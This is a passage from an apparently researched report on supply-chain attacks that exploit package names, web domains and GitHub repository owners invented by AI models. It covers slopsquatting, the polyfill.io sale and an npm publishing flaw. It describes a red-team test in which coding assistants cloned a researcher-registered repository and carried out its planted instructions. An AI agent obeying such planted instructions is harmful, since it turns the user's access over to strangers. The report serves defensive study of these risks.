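Churilov found that at least 23 of the names that models suggest had once belonged to malicious packages, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI, all of which the registries had removed. These names are not among the 2,282 because the npm packages existed before the models wrote the names, and the removed PyPI packages have no creation date to compare. Churilov calls them natural targets for slopsquatting because models still suggest them after the malware has been removed.

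When npm removes a malicious package, it publishes a *security placeholder*, an empty package that holds the name and warns anyone who installs it. In January 2018, npm deleted some packages as spam without leaving placeholders, and other users published new versions under 11 of the names, according to npm's incident report. All 13 of Churilov's npm names had placeholders, so a stranger cannot now use them. The ten PyPI names are safe only if the administrators prohibited their reuse, which they routinely do after removing malware. ReversingLabs, a security company, documented a case in which this protection was missing and somebody reused the name of a removed PyPI package to spread malware.

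The names of *unpublished* npm packages, which their owners withdrew, are easier to take. Under npm's rules, an owner can unpublish a new package within 72 hours if no other package depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. A new owner can publish under the name 24 hours after all versions are removed. A reference pinned to an old version will then fail, because version numbers are never reused, but a reference with no version will fetch whatever the new owner has published. Churilov found 15 such names among the models' suggestions, and two of them also had a record of malware.

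### The risk from fifty references

Suppose that an organisation's code and documentation contain 50 different invented names, all unregistered today. If each has a 1.1 per cent chance of being claimed in the next six months, and the chances are independent, the probability that somebody claims at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.011)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.42.

At the April 2026 rates, 50 inventions correspond to at least a thousand package mentions, so this describes a large body of AI-written text.

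The probability of known malware is much smaller. Only one of the 2,282 names is known to have received any, which gives

1 − (1 − 1/2,282)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.022,

or about 2 per cent. A single event is a poor basis for an estimate, and the 95 per cent range around this figure runs from well under 0.1 per cent to about 11 per cent. There is a second uncertainty in the 22 packages that nobody inspected. If all of them were malicious, the probability would be about 40 per cent. This is unlikely, since the packages were still on the registries in November, but it shows that the 2 per cent counts only the malware that somebody has found. Somebody must also run the install command before any of it does harm.

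Registrations are probably not independent of one another. In June and July 2025, a single campaign published 1,525 projects on PyPI in about two weeks, from more than 250 accounts. When names are registered in batches like this, the average number lost can stay the same (0.55 of the 50 in this example), but most organisations would lose none and an unlucky one would lose several at once.

### Why a registration does not show intent

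Researchers and defenders register names that models invent, either to study them or to keep attackers from using them. An honest developer may also choose one, because these names sound natural for the task. Attackers can arrive at the same name without consulting a model, too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Move Past Typosquatting to Realistic Package Impersonation* reports on 4,309 malicious packages examined by the security company Sonatype. Of these, 91 per cent used plausible variants of real names, such as a likely plugin or helper, and only 9 per cent relied on misspellings. Even malware under an invented name is therefore weak evidence that its author took the name from a model.

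The PyPI campaign of 2025 illustrates the difficulty. PyPI's administrators learned of it from a user to whom Claude Sonnet 4 had recommended a project that did not exist. But PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) suggests that the names came instead from the commands that popular packages install, which often differ from the packages' own names. The campaign's 1,525 projects contained no code, and the administrators thought that it might have been a rehearsal for an attack. They removed all the projects, and nobody has established what the publisher wanted.

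Finding harmful code in a package doesn't show that a model invented its name either. In October 2025 Koi Security reported 126 npm packages, with over 86,000 downloads in total, in a campaign it called PhantomRaven. Each package contained a harmless script and a web address, from which npm fetched further code during installation. That code collected email addresses and details of the victim's computer and build systems. Koi Security said that the author had chosen names that models invent, and gave examples that shorten the name of a real package. It did not report testing whether any model produced those names. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found 88 more packages. Some of these imitated a company's private packages, which is closer to dependency confusion than to registering invented names.

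In March 2026 the packages' author told Misal and Raj that there was no malicious intent and that the data were meant to prove to companies that they were vulnerable, perhaps for a reward. Misal and Raj listed reasons to doubt this: the code gathered far more data than such a proof required, nothing in the packages mentioned research, and the author kept changing account names. They still softened their wording after this exchange because the data-gathering code was gone. The author had replaced the code on one server with a harmless script, and another server had stopped responding. This disabled data collection in all 88 packages without a new version on npm, and the same mechanism could have made harmless packages dangerous.

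### Malicious cases and demonstrations

The clearest malicious case involving an invented name is the npm package in Churilov's data. A model generated the name when no such package existed, and somebody later published malware under it. But nobody knows whether the attacker had seen the name in a model's output, or whether anyone installed the package because a model's output included it.

The largest campaign labelled as slopsquatting has a weaker connection to names invented by models. In August 2026 an attacker published more than 700 npm packages within 48 hours, all of which downloaded malware for Windows, macOS and Linux. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* says only that the names appeared to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated, a remark that The Hacker News (2026) repeated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm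 With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counts 846 packages and describes names that combine a few fixed terms with other words. Neither analysis shows that a model had ever suggested any of the names.

Secondary accounts can make the evidence look stronger than it is. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* lists one npm package as a confirmed malicious case, but that package is on Koi Security's list for PhantomRaven, the campaign whose author disputes that it was malicious.

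The best-known cases are researchers' demonstrations. According to the security company Aikido, Lanyado's harmless package under an invented name had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, after Alibaba had copied the install command into a project's public instructions. An Aikido researcher registered another invented name, react-codeshift, in January 2026, before any attacker did. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that other researchers used invented names in July 2026 to run code through popular AI assistants. These demonstrations are good evidence that people and agents will install such packages, but they don't show how often criminals publish them.

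### A rare event that could reach many users

On the evidence so far, attacks through invented names are rare. Over six months, only one of 2,282 names is known to have been registered maliciously. The 104 shared names would reach the most users, since each appeared about 26 times in the models' output, compared with fewer than two times for the average remaining name. An attacker studying these models would have started with the shared names, and anybody could have downloaded the list, but strangers registered only one of them and left it empty.

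A low registration rate gives little protection, because the number of victims does not depend on the proportion of invented names that attackers register. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Hallucinations Create “Slopsquatting” Supply Chain Threat*, Socket warned in 2025 that a single registered name could cause widespread compromise if AI tools recommended it widely. The download figures for Lanyado's package make this credible, since one name and one copied command were enough to produce them. An attacker needs only one such name and can find it for the price of some model queries.

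Both readings are compatible with the data, because the 1.1 per cent describes what people did between April and November 2026, and they may act differently next year. The registries are changing too. Churilov assumes that neither registry reviews first uploads, but GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced in late July that npm scans new versions for malware before making them available. This should stop some attacks, but it is less likely to stop packages like PhantomRaven's, which kept the harmful code on an outside server. The August campaign reached npm about a week after the announcement. The measured rate is a reason not to panic about any one invented name in a team's code, but it would be unwise to rely on it for names that stay in use for years.

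## Web domains that do not exist yet or have lapsed

Unlike package names, which are free to register and need no renewal, web domains lapse if their holders miss a bill or lose interest and stop paying. Strangers can then register an address that used to work. Models also invent domains, as they do package names, and Li and Gao found invented domains in generated code for every programming language they tested.

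### From expiry to a new holder

People register domains for one to ten years at a time through companies called registrars. ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, requires registrars to remind the holder about a month before a domain expires and again about a week before (*Expired Registration Recovery Policy (ERRP) and Expired Domain Deletion Policy (EDDP)*). What happens after expiry depends on the domain's ending and the registrar. For generic endings such as .com, the holder has up to 45 days after expiry to renew as usual, according to Nominet's *Domain Lifecycle*, and the website may keep working during this time. A 30-day redemption period follows, when the website and email stop working, according to ICANN's *Q27 Life Cycle Diagram*. The old holder can still recover the domain during this period, for a fee that the registrar Dynadot puts at $70 to $250 or more. If they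 don't, anyone can register it five days after the period ends.

These periods add up to 80 days, but the website is down for only the last 35. Someone who tests every link once a month would normally see a failure before a stranger could take over the domain. Someone who tests every three months could find the link working both times, even though the domain had changed hands in between. Dynadot says automated systems often capture released domains quickly, so the failure may not last long. If the holder sells the domain, the site may never go down.

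Lapsed domains attract criminals because security filters may still trust them. *Phishing Empire Runs Undetected on Google, Cloudflare*, a press report that a forum user reposted, describes a 48,000-host operation that used expired domains with good reputations to imitate well-known brands.

### What the new holder gains

The consequences depend on what the artifact does with the address. If a web page loads a script from that address, the new holder's code runs in every visitor's browser with the same powers as the page's own code. It can read what visitors type or send them to another site. An encrypted (HTTPS) connection doesn't prevent this, because the new holder runs the server, and HTTPS authenticates the server and not the content, as W3C's *Subresource Integrity* (2026) explains.

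A program may also send data to the address. *Phantom Squatting* (2026), a study of invented domains by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the example of a developer who asks an assistant how to set up notifications about software builds. The assistant supplies a plausible address at a domain that nobody owns. Whoever registers the domain then receives the build reports and perhaps passwords. Checking a content hash doesn't prevent this, because the program sends the data before it receives any content to check.

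An address in a setup guide or a chat answer may only take the reader to a page, such as a login page, where they must still type a password or download a file before any harm is done. An AI agent that opens the same address might act on instructions it finds there without a person deciding anything, which is why Unit 42 considers agents the most serious targets.

### Two million addresses from two models

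Unit 42 began with 913 global brands in fields such as finance, healthcare, government and logistics. A research program gathered information on each brand's products and websites and generated questions about them, such as a request for the billing page of a postal service's online marketplace. The questions exploited known weaknesses of models, including their tendency to accept a false premise. After removing near-duplicates, Unit 42 had 685,339 prompts. It ran them at three temperature settings on two small, cheap models that it did not name, one released in April 2025 and the other in June 2025. It ignored answers that contained no web address.

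The answers contained 2.1 million distinct addresses, of which 809,455 (37 per cent) did not lead to a working site. The share was 44.6 per cent for the April model and 27.5 per cent for the June model. Lowering the temperature from 1.5 to 0.1 only reduced the share from 43.1 to 34.6 per cent, so, as with package names, an invented address is often the model's most likely output.

Users would probably see a much lower share. Unit 42 designed the prompts to provoke inventions, and it counted each distinct address once. A brand's real home page therefore counts once even if a model gives it hundreds of times, and so does an invented address that appears only once. Other research offers some evidence that the problem is common. Security Magazine quotes an executive at the security company Darktrace on research in which about a third of the domains that a model supplied were unregistered, parked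 or unavailable. This figure also overstates how many domains a stranger could register, because a parked domain already has an owner.

Security databases flagged 13,229 of the addresses, or about one in 160, as malicious. Two thirds of these sites spread malware, and 16 per cent were phishing sites, which imitate a trusted organisation to steal passwords or card details. The rate was similar for both models (0.64 and 0.56 per cent) and hardly changed with temperature. The flagged addresses already existed, and Unit 42 does not report how many were invented addresses that attackers had registered. Some may have come from the models' training data, or may be legitimate sites that had been hacked. The figure is good evidence that models pass on dangerous addresses, but it can't be used to estimate how often attackers register invented ones.

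### How many domains are free

In the web address `https://docs.example.com/install`, the registered domain is `example.com`, the subdomain is `docs`, and the path is `/install`. If a model invents the path, only the site's operator can put something there. If it invents the subdomain, the domain's holder normally controls that too. A stranger can claim the address only if the domain itself is unregistered.

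Of the 809,455 dead addresses, Unit 42 classes 49.7 per cent as invented paths on registered domains, 39.5 per cent as invented subdomains of existing domains, and 10.8 per cent, or about 87,630 addresses, as wholly invented domains. Of the June model's addresses, 27.5 per cent were dead, and a fifth of those used wholly invented domains, which is 5.5 per cent of all the addresses it produced. The published totals imply about 2.7 per cent for the April model. The June model therefore gave attackers about twice as many opportunities per address, even though a smaller share of its addresses were dead.

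Unit 42 also reports that the dead addresses contain about 250,000 different unregistered domains, which is hard to reconcile with the 10.8 per cent. Those 87,630 addresses can contain at most 87,630 domains, so about 162,000 of the unregistered domains would have to come from addresses with an invented path or subdomain. By Unit 42's definitions, those addresses are on domains that exist.

The classes may describe the form of an address rather than who owns its domain. In both of the postal cases below, the models put a prefix such as `admin.` in front of a domain that nobody had registered. If Unit 42 classed these as subdomain errors, the larger count could be right. The class of invented paths is also odd, because Unit 42 found dead addresses by looking them up in the domain name system (DNS), which ignores the path and so can't reveal a missing page on a working site. The number of free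 domains could be anywhere from tens of thousands to 250,000, and anyone quoting the higher figure should mention the doubt.

### The delay between output and registration

Unit 42 put the unregistered domains on a watchlist and checked new registrations against it. For each match it calculated what it calls the adversarial exploitation window,

D = t(registration) − t(first output),

where the first output is the first time a model produced the domain in the study. If D is positive, the researchers saw the name before an attacker registered it. If D is negative, the attacker was first. Unit 42 describes six cases.

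| Imitated organisation | D | What Unit 42 found |
|---|---|---|
| A postal service's online marketplace | 23 days | A copy of the marketplace that stole card and bank details |
| A regional European bank | 35 days | A new registration of a domain that had existed before |
| A sports betting company | 40 days | A fake betting site aimed at Bangladesh |
| Another sports betting company | 45 days | A similar site by the same registrant, who registered both within 18 minutes |
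| A national postal delivery service | 51 days | A fake page offering a malicious Android app |
| A commercial bank in the United Arab Emirates | −11 months | A page that stole the logins of database administrators |

In the 23-day case, the two models produced 13 addresses at the domain on 8 March 2026, some of them at the lowest temperature. An attacker registered the domain on 31 March and put up a fake marketplace, and Unit 42 detected the registration the same day. In the 51-day case, the addresses appeared on 18 February, and the domain was registered on 10 April.

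These delays measure how much warning a watchlist gave in these cases, which is useful to a defender, but not how fast attackers react. Each delay is counted from when Unit 42 first asked, but both models had been public since the first half of 2025 and could have given the same answer to anyone. If Unit 42 had asked in October 2025, the delays for the same registrations would have been five months longer. Unit 42 published the study on 30 June 2026, and the earliest output it dates is from February, so it had little chance to observe delays of more than a few months.

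Unit 42 also doesn't report how many of the watchlist domains anyone registered, for any purpose. Churilov reports that people registered 1.1 per cent of invented package names in six months, but there is no equivalent rate for invented domains.

### Whether the attackers asked a model

The six cases don't establish Unit 42's conclusion that attackers are registering invented domains to intercept traffic from AI systems. Two of the six domains were a bank's name with an added word such as "business" or "login", which an attacker imitating the bank could think of without a model.

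Criminals were already registering such names in very large numbers. Cyberwarzone's *Unit 42 Links Smishing Triad to 194 000 Malicious Domains* describes an earlier Unit 42 investigation of a single phishing group that had used 28,045 domains imitating the United States Postal Service. Criminals also imitate new brands. Jungco (2026), in *186 Fake AI Domains Tied to ClickFix, Search Hijacks*, describes 186 domains that imitated AI companies. With so many registrations, a long watchlist will produce some matches by chance.

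A rough calculation shows how many. A list of 250,000 domains for 913 brands has about 274 per brand. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 500,000 plausible names for each brand and that criminals pick ten of them at random, without consulting a model. The expected number of matches is

913 × 274 × 10 / 500,000 ≈ 5,

which happens to be the number of cases with a positive delay. The inputs are invented, and Unit 42 may have found matches that it did not describe. But criminals don't choose at random. They prefer obvious names, and so do models, which makes a coincidence more likely than the formula suggests. Unit 42 takes it as a sign of danger when two unrelated models agree on a name. A name that is obvious to two models is probably obvious to a criminal as well.

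The Emirati bank's domain is the best evidence for coincidence. The attacker registered it on 1 April 2025, at least two months before the June model was released, so that model can't have suggested it. Unit 42 says that both models came out before anyone registered the malicious domains, and concludes from this that the models did not learn the names from training data. But at least one of the models came out after this domain was registered. The European bank's domain is also a doubtful example of an invented name, since it had been registered before and may have been mentioned in a model's training data.

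In the marketplace case, the attacker also used an AI coding assistant to build the fake site. Unit 42 reports, based on the assistant's logs, that it copied real shop pages and wrote the server code. Unit 42 does not report that the attacker asked the assistant for a domain name.

Unit 42 does not report a comparison like Churilov's, which would be stronger evidence. It would test whether attackers registered the names that the models produced more often than equally plausible names that the models did not produce. Records of visitors who reached the fake sites from an AI system's answer would be better still, but Unit 42 does not report those either.

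Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Unit 42's article lists the company's products as protection, and *How AI Hallucinations Create New Security Risks for Users*, a post by Singh, one of its product managers, advertises a web filter that watches for invented domains. This is no reason to reject the counts, but claims like the flaw being "inherently unpatchable" go well beyond them.

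The attacker's reasoning makes no difference to the person who follows the link. A model that suggested the Emirates bank's domain in early 2026 would have sent its user to a working phishing site, whether or not the attacker had used a model.

### The sale of polyfill.io

The best-documented case of a domain becoming dangerous is polyfill.io, which was a real domain rather than an invented one. A *polyfill* is code that gives an old browser a feature it lacks. The polyfill.io service detected each visitor's browser and returned only the code that browser needed. Willison (2024) explains in *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* that the Financial Times originally developed it, and that sites were drawn to a single shared service because it could vary the code for each browser. Website owners added one line to their pages and had nothing further to maintain.

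The project's creator, Andrew Betts, never owned the domain. c/side's *The Polyfill attack explained* quotes a contributor who said it passed from the newspaper's web team to community management, and the last maintainer sold it. In February 2024 a little-known company called Funnull bought the domain and the project's GitHub account. Websites that used the service went on loading the script, now from the new owner, without having to change anything.

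Soon after the sale, Sauleau and Tremante, who worked at Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for millions of websites, warned in *polyfill.io now available on cdnjs* that every site with the link now depended on Funnull. They offered a copy of the service at a different address. Anyone who inspected the script then would probably have found nothing wrong, because the earliest malicious code recorded in Cloudflare (2024) dates from 8 June, more than three months after the sale.

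*Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024), by Sansec, a security company that specialises in online shops, made the attack public on 25 June. The script was sending some visitors to a betting site, and more than 100,000 websites had embedded it, including JSTOR, the journal archive, and the World Economic Forum. Sansec published one version of the malicious code, which ignored desktop computers and logged-in site administrators, and delayed running if it found software that measures visits. Phone users who came from another website were always candidates for redirection, while those who opened the page directly were candidates only 10 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the hour. A developer who opened the page directly on a phone five times, at an hour with the lower rate, would have had at least a 59 per cent chance of seeing nothing unusual (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

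For web addresses, the notation c(r, t) should therefore become c(r, t, v), because the content also depends on the visitor v. A reviewer who checks an address on a laptop learns little about what a customer on a phone receives, even at the same moment.

Within days, Cloudflare began to replace the link automatically in its free customers' pages. It decided not to block the domain, because by some estimates almost 4 per cent of all websites used it and many might have stopped working. On 27 June the registrar, Namecheap, suspended the domain. But five days later 384,773 hosts still referred to the service, 182 of them with US government addresses, according to *July 2* (2024) by Censys, a company that scans the internet. A host is not the same as a website, so this number can't be compared directly with Sansec's. In TechRadar's *Polyfill code breach much bigger than previously thought, with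 nearly 400,000customers affected*, a Censys researcher warned that the attack could resume if the domain were released or transferred.

In May 2025, the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* announced sanctions against Funnull, mainly for supporting investment fraud, and stated that the company had bought the code and altered it to redirect visitors. SecurityWeek's *Polyfill Supply Chain Attack Impacting 100k Sites Linked to North Korea* reports that the security company Hudson Rock says it found passwords for the service's control systems in data stolen from a North Korean hacker's computer.

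No study seems to have counted how often AI-written code links to lapsed or sold domains. Such a count would probably be useful, given cases like polyfill.io. A great many web pages linked to polyfill.io before 2024, and models learned to write web pages from examples like these, so a model without newer information could still recommend it.

### A content hash for web pages

Browsers also have a content-hash check, called *Subresource Integrity*. A page's developer puts a script's hash in an `integrity` attribute beside the script's address, and the browser won't run a script that doesn't match it, as MDN's *Subresource Integrity* explains. The server that supplies the script must also permit other sites to use it this way. If someone else takes over the domain, they can stop the script from working but can't make the browser run a different one.

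A model can't work out the hash of a file it hasn't downloaded, so a hash it writes from memory may be false, like an invented package name. The browser will then block even the correct script. Blocking the script is safe, but a developer in a hurry may fix the page by deleting the integrity attribute. A mistake in the name of the hash method is worse, because under W3C's rules the browser ignores a method it doesn't recognise. If the attribute contains no other hash, the script runs unchecked.

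Subresource Integrity did not suit polyfill.io, because the service sent different scripts to different browsers. In *Dynamic JavaScript and SRI*, Eden (2018) found that Firefox received a nearly empty script and Opera a long one. The project's documentation said that a site would need a separate hash for each combination of address and browser. As a reader of Eden's post pointed out and W3C's text confirms, the integrity attribute accepts several hashes, and the browser runs the script if any of them matches. But the site's author would have to find every version in advance and repeat the work after every update. With, say, 30 versions and monthly updates, that would be 360 hashes a year.

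Hashes also don't work for addresses that always deliver the newest release, because every legitimate update would break the page. jsDelivr, a content delivery network, tells its users to add hashes only to links whose content will never change, and never to links that accept a range of versions.

A hash also covers only one file. Frontend Masters' *Script Integrity* points out that polyfill.io's script could load further code after it started, which a hash on the original script would not have covered. A newer setting, Integrity-Policy, closes part of this gap by telling the browser to refuse any outside script that comes without a hash. It also has a mode that only reports violations, so a site's owner can find the scripts without hashes before blocking them.

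Eden recommended that sites keep their own copy of any script that a hash can't protect, or run the service themselves, as The Guardian was already doing with polyfill.io's code in 2018. A site that did this had to install updates itself, but the sale of the polyfill.io domain in 2024 could not change what the site's visitors received.

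## Repository links, renamed accounts and movable version labels

When Funnull bought polyfill.io, it also acquired the project's GitHub account, which let it control what the project's repository links delivered. Accounts are free, so they don't lapse over an unpaid bill as domains can, but owners rename and delete them. Owners can also move a version label to different code. Models invent account names too.

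### From a name to a commit

Take a GitHub Actions configuration file that loads a build plugin with the line `owner/repo@v4`, where all three parts are placeholders. Each time the build runs, GitHub looks up which repository has that name, following a redirect if the owner has moved it. It then looks up which commit, or saved state of the code, the label `v4` marks, and delivers that commit's files. The build machine runs them, often with access to the passwords that the project uses to publish its software. In the notation used so far,

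c(r, t) = F(Lₜ(Nₜ(owner/repo), v4)),

where Nₜ is GitHub's directory of repository names at time t, Lₜ is the repository's list of labels at that time, and F gives the files of a commit. Only F never changes. A plain repository link has no label, so someone who follows it, or an agent that *clones* the repository (downloads a complete copy), normally gets the newest commit on the main branch.

Replacing the label with a full 40-character commit hash makes Lₜ unnecessary. The name may later lead to a different repository, but that repository can't deliver different code under the same hash.

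| Later event | Reference to a branch | Reference to a tag | Reference to a full commit hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer publishes a change | The new code runs | The old code runs, unless the maintainer moves the tag | The old code runs |
| An intruder moves the tag | No effect | The intruder's code runs | The old code runs |
| A stranger takes over the old account name and recreates the repository | The stranger's code runs | The stranger's code runs if it has the same tag | The build stops, or runs an exact copy of the old code |
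| The owner deletes the repository | The build stops | The build stops | The build stops |

A model that writes a commit hash from memory may get it wrong, as it may with the hashes of web scripts, and a wrong hash will stop the build.

### Eleven weaknesses in code from older models

Li and Gao counted errors in repository links, build plugins, packages and web addresses. They collected 104,782 programming questions from Stack Overflow and gave each to the models in four forms: as written, with a request for example code, with a request for one package, and with a request for five packages. They also asked for a complete GitHub Actions file in another 20,010 prompts. They then looked up every package, address, account and plugin in the answers.

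| Weakness | Range across the four models |
|---|---|
| Invented packages | 33.0–52.8% |
| Invented or lapsed domains | 1.7–3.4% |
| Invented GitHub accounts | 5.8–18.0% |
| Build plugins that could not be found | 70.3–96.0% |
| Invented plugin versions | 2.2–9.1% |
| Plugin versions that are both a branch and a tag | Fewer than 20 cases |
| Web libraries in versions with known flaws | 4.6–7.0% |
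| Build files that would run a stranger's text as a command | 0.1–2.2% |
| Files missing from a domain that exists | 13.3–23.3% |
| Packages marked as abandoned by their owners | 2.6–4.7% |
| Plugins that have moved and work through a redirect | 0.37–0.64% |

These rates are historical, and some need careful interpretation even for their time. The package rates are averages over five languages and four ways of asking. PHP packages have two-part names, and the models often gave only one part, which counts as inventing a package. GPT-4o mini did this in 61 per cent of cases when the prompt asked for one PHP package. Its invention rate for Python was 8.4 per cent on questions as written and 37.1 per cent when the prompt demanded a package, so the prompt's wording explains much of the overall rate.

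The plugin rate probably counts each distinct plugin once, because nearly every build file starts with the same few official plugins, which exist, and a count of every mention could hardly reach 96 per cent. The share that a stranger could claim is much smaller. Only 15 to 35 per cent of the accounts named in references to missing plugins were available to register. The rest already had holders, and only those holders could create the missing plugins. However, many references can name the same available account. Llama 3.1 8B placed 26 invented plugins under one account that did not exist.

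A build fails immediately if a plugin or version is missing, so the danger, as with packages, is mainly in files that nobody runs for a while.

Invented versions were often far too high. For one plugin whose newest major version was 3, GPT-4o mini wrote 23. Only somebody with write access to the repository could create the missing version label. Li and Gao suggest that an outsider could get it added by proposing a change, but a proposed change can only offer new code. Their method checked only tags and branches, so if the models wrote any commit hashes, it would have counted correct ones as invented versions.

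In the few cases where a repository has a branch and a tag with the same name, GitHub Actions uses the branch by default, according to Li and Gao. A maintainer, or an intruder with the maintainer's access, could then change what `@v4` delivers without touching the tag.

### Newer models and newer repositories

People who ask an assistant to clone a project usually give only the project's name, so the assistant has to supply the owner. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, measured how often the assistant gets the owner wrong. They use the term "HalluSquatting" for registering names that models wrongly supply, which extends slopsquatting from packages to repositories and other resources.

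The first test used six models without tools: two 2025 versions each of Gemini, GPT and Claude. For each of 15 repositories, each model wrote a clone command 100 times. For the ten repositories that had appeared in 2025 and were popular at the time of the study, 92.4 per cent of the commands were wrong. Error rates ranged from 72.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100 per cent for both Gemini models. For the five famous repositories created between 2013 and 2018, the error rate was 0.9 per cent.

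Models probably did better on the old repositories because those appear thousands of times in the training data, while the new ones don't appear at all. The only new repositories that any model got right were created before that model's training data ended. A newly popular project is therefore the worst case, because many people ask for it before any model has learned who owns it. However, the two groups also differed in popularity. The old repositories each had more than 180,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), and most of the new ones had between 8,000 and 30,000. Models might also do badly on old but obscure repositories, which the study did not include.

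A stranger can impersonate only some of the wrong owners. In 27 per cent of the answers about new repositories, the account name was available to register, though the share ranged from 2.8 to 58 per cent between repositories. In most of the other answers the account belonged to somebody, so the command would fail or, if that person had a repository of the same name, download the wrong project.

The paper's abstract gives error rates of "up to 85%" for cloning and "up to 100%" for installing skills, which are the highest rates for particular combinations of model and resource. Press reports are likely to repeat these figures. The cloning figure doesn't match the paper's results, in which 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a new repository had an error rate of 100 per cent. The averages of 92.4, 27 and 0.9 per cent are more useful, as long as each is quoted with the kind of repository it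 describes.

Different companies' models sometimes made the same mistake. Of the 1,616 distinct wrong answers, 18 used an account name that was free to register and came from two or more models. Li and Gao had found that only about 1 per cent of invented accounts overlapped between models. The tasks may explain the difference. Spira and colleagues put a repository's name in every prompt, which gave all the models the same starting point, whereas Li and Gao's models had to come up with both the account name and the repository name.

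### Assistants that search before they download

A coding agent can look up a repository's owner before cloning it. Spira and colleagues tested this mainly with Cursor CLI, which runs on several companies' models. In 1,381 attempts to clone recent repositories, the agent was right 93.4 per cent of the time when it searched the web first and 0.9 per cent of the time when it didn't. It skipped the search in about a third of the attempts.

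The agent chose when to search, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the gap is large, and the same kind of request failed almost every time without tools, so it is hard to credit anything except the search. Some of the remaining errors came from one repository whose name clashed with others. For that repository, even the safest way of asking produced a wrong answer about half the time.

Whether an agent searches depends on the model, the application and the wording of the request. In Cursor CLI, Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors in 155 valid attempts on recent repositories, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31 per cent of its attempts and was wrong in 71.5 per cent. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, searched in about 15 per cent of 500 attempts, and all of its correct answers came after a search. In tests of wording, Gemini 3 Flash searched 99 per cent of the time when the user said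 "clone" and a name, but 2 per cent of the time when the user asked it to print the command. Its error rate was 12 per cent with the first wording and 98 per cent with the second. Presumably the model rarely searched in the second case because the request resembles a writing task. Users who ask for a command so they can inspect it before running it may therefore get a worse one.

The researchers also registered one free account and put test instructions in a repository there. Six coding assistants each had 20 attempts at every version of the test. They downloaded the repository in 35 to 100 per cent of attempts and carried out the instructions in 20 to 65 per cent. So the error can lead an agent to follow a stranger's instructions, with whatever access the agent has to the user's computer.

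Skills, sets of instructions and code that teach an assistant a task, gave still higher rates for a different reason. On ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source assistant OpenClaw, each skill has a displayed title and a separate identifier. Users tend to ask for a skill by its title, and the assistant has to work out the identifier. In 127 of 140 attempts (91 per cent) with 14 skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced an identifier that nobody had registered. The researchers chose these skills because their names were likely to cause such errors, so the figure doesn't describe the average skill. For one of the 14, the model was wrong in only two attempts out of ten. Better training data would not solve this problem, because the marketplace's own installation guide contributes to it.

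Spira and colleagues recommend that developers build the search into the tool that fetches resources, so that an agent can't download anything without searching first. This recommendation follows directly from their measurements, and the search runs regardless of how the user words the request. As with packages, it works best while nobody has claimed the invented names. Li and Gao's remedy, asking the model to confirm its own package names, would help less here because a model can't confirm the owner of a project it has never read about.

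The researchers also suggest changes for the platforms. GitHub could forbid two owners from using the same repository name, but this would conflict with *forking*, which means copying someone else's project into your own account to work on it. It would also let the first owner to use a common word as a repository name keep it from everyone else. Reserving the likeliest wrong names and redirecting them to the real project seems more practical. The list would be short, since only 18 free names were shared between models for ten repositories, but the platform would have to extend it whenever a new project became popular.

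### Redirects that work until somebody breaks them

An old name can be more misleading than an invented one because GitHub redirects it, so a link test reports no error. Li and Gao found such redirects for between one in 270 and one in 156 plugins in the generated build files. The models had learned the old addresses but not that the projects had moved.

None of these plugins was open to takeover when Li and Gao checked, because all the old accounts still existed and nobody else could register their names. The risk depends entirely on later events. If the holder of an old account deletes it, a stranger may be able to claim the name and break the redirect. The holder could also break it today by creating a repository with the old name. Often the holder will be the plugin's own author, who moved the project to an organisation's account and kept the personal one, but the reference now depends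 on two accounts instead of one.

GitHub limits the danger by permanently retiring the names of repositories that had more than 100 clones in the week before the owner renamed or deleted the account (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). This protects popular projects well, but a repository that had few clones that week stays exposed no matter how many people later follow the old link, and a model may keep recommending that link for years. Replacing the old address with the current one removes the dependence on the redirect.

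### A registry that trusted a name

Renamed repositories also caused a flaw in npm itself, which the company Bloom Security made public in October 2026. The reference in this case was in npm's record of who may publish a package, not in anybody's code.

Since July 2025, npm maintainers have been able to publish packages through Trusted Publishing instead of using a long-lived password that an attacker could steal. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository, and which build file in it, may publish the package. When that build runs, GitHub issues a signed token that identifies the repository, and npm exchanges the token for permission to publish that lasts a few minutes.

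As Zorz explains, npm identified the repository by its name. GitHub also gives each repository and each account a permanent number and puts both numbers in the token, but npm did not check them. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, whoever took over the old name could obtain the right to publish new versions of the package. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that npm relied on the name only until the repository had published its first version. The exposed packages were therefore those whose maintainers had set up the system but gave up the repository's name before using it to publish from that repository.

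Bloom found more than 1,500 such packages, with over a million combined downloads a month, an average of roughly 700 each. It counted only names that a stranger could claim, excluding those GitHub had retired, and confirmed the flaw on a package of its own. Golan Myers, the researcher who described the work, said nobody knows whether an attacker has used the flaw.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed it three days later. The fix came on 2 October, 118 days after the report. A new Trusted Publishing record now expires after 48 hours unless the repository publishes something, and the first publication ties the record to the repository's permanent ID number. The time limit shortens the gap between check and use. The ID number works like the file handle in MITRE's example, because it refers to the repository itself rather than its name. Zorz points out that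 GitHub has not said whether it applied the stronger check to records already in use before the change.

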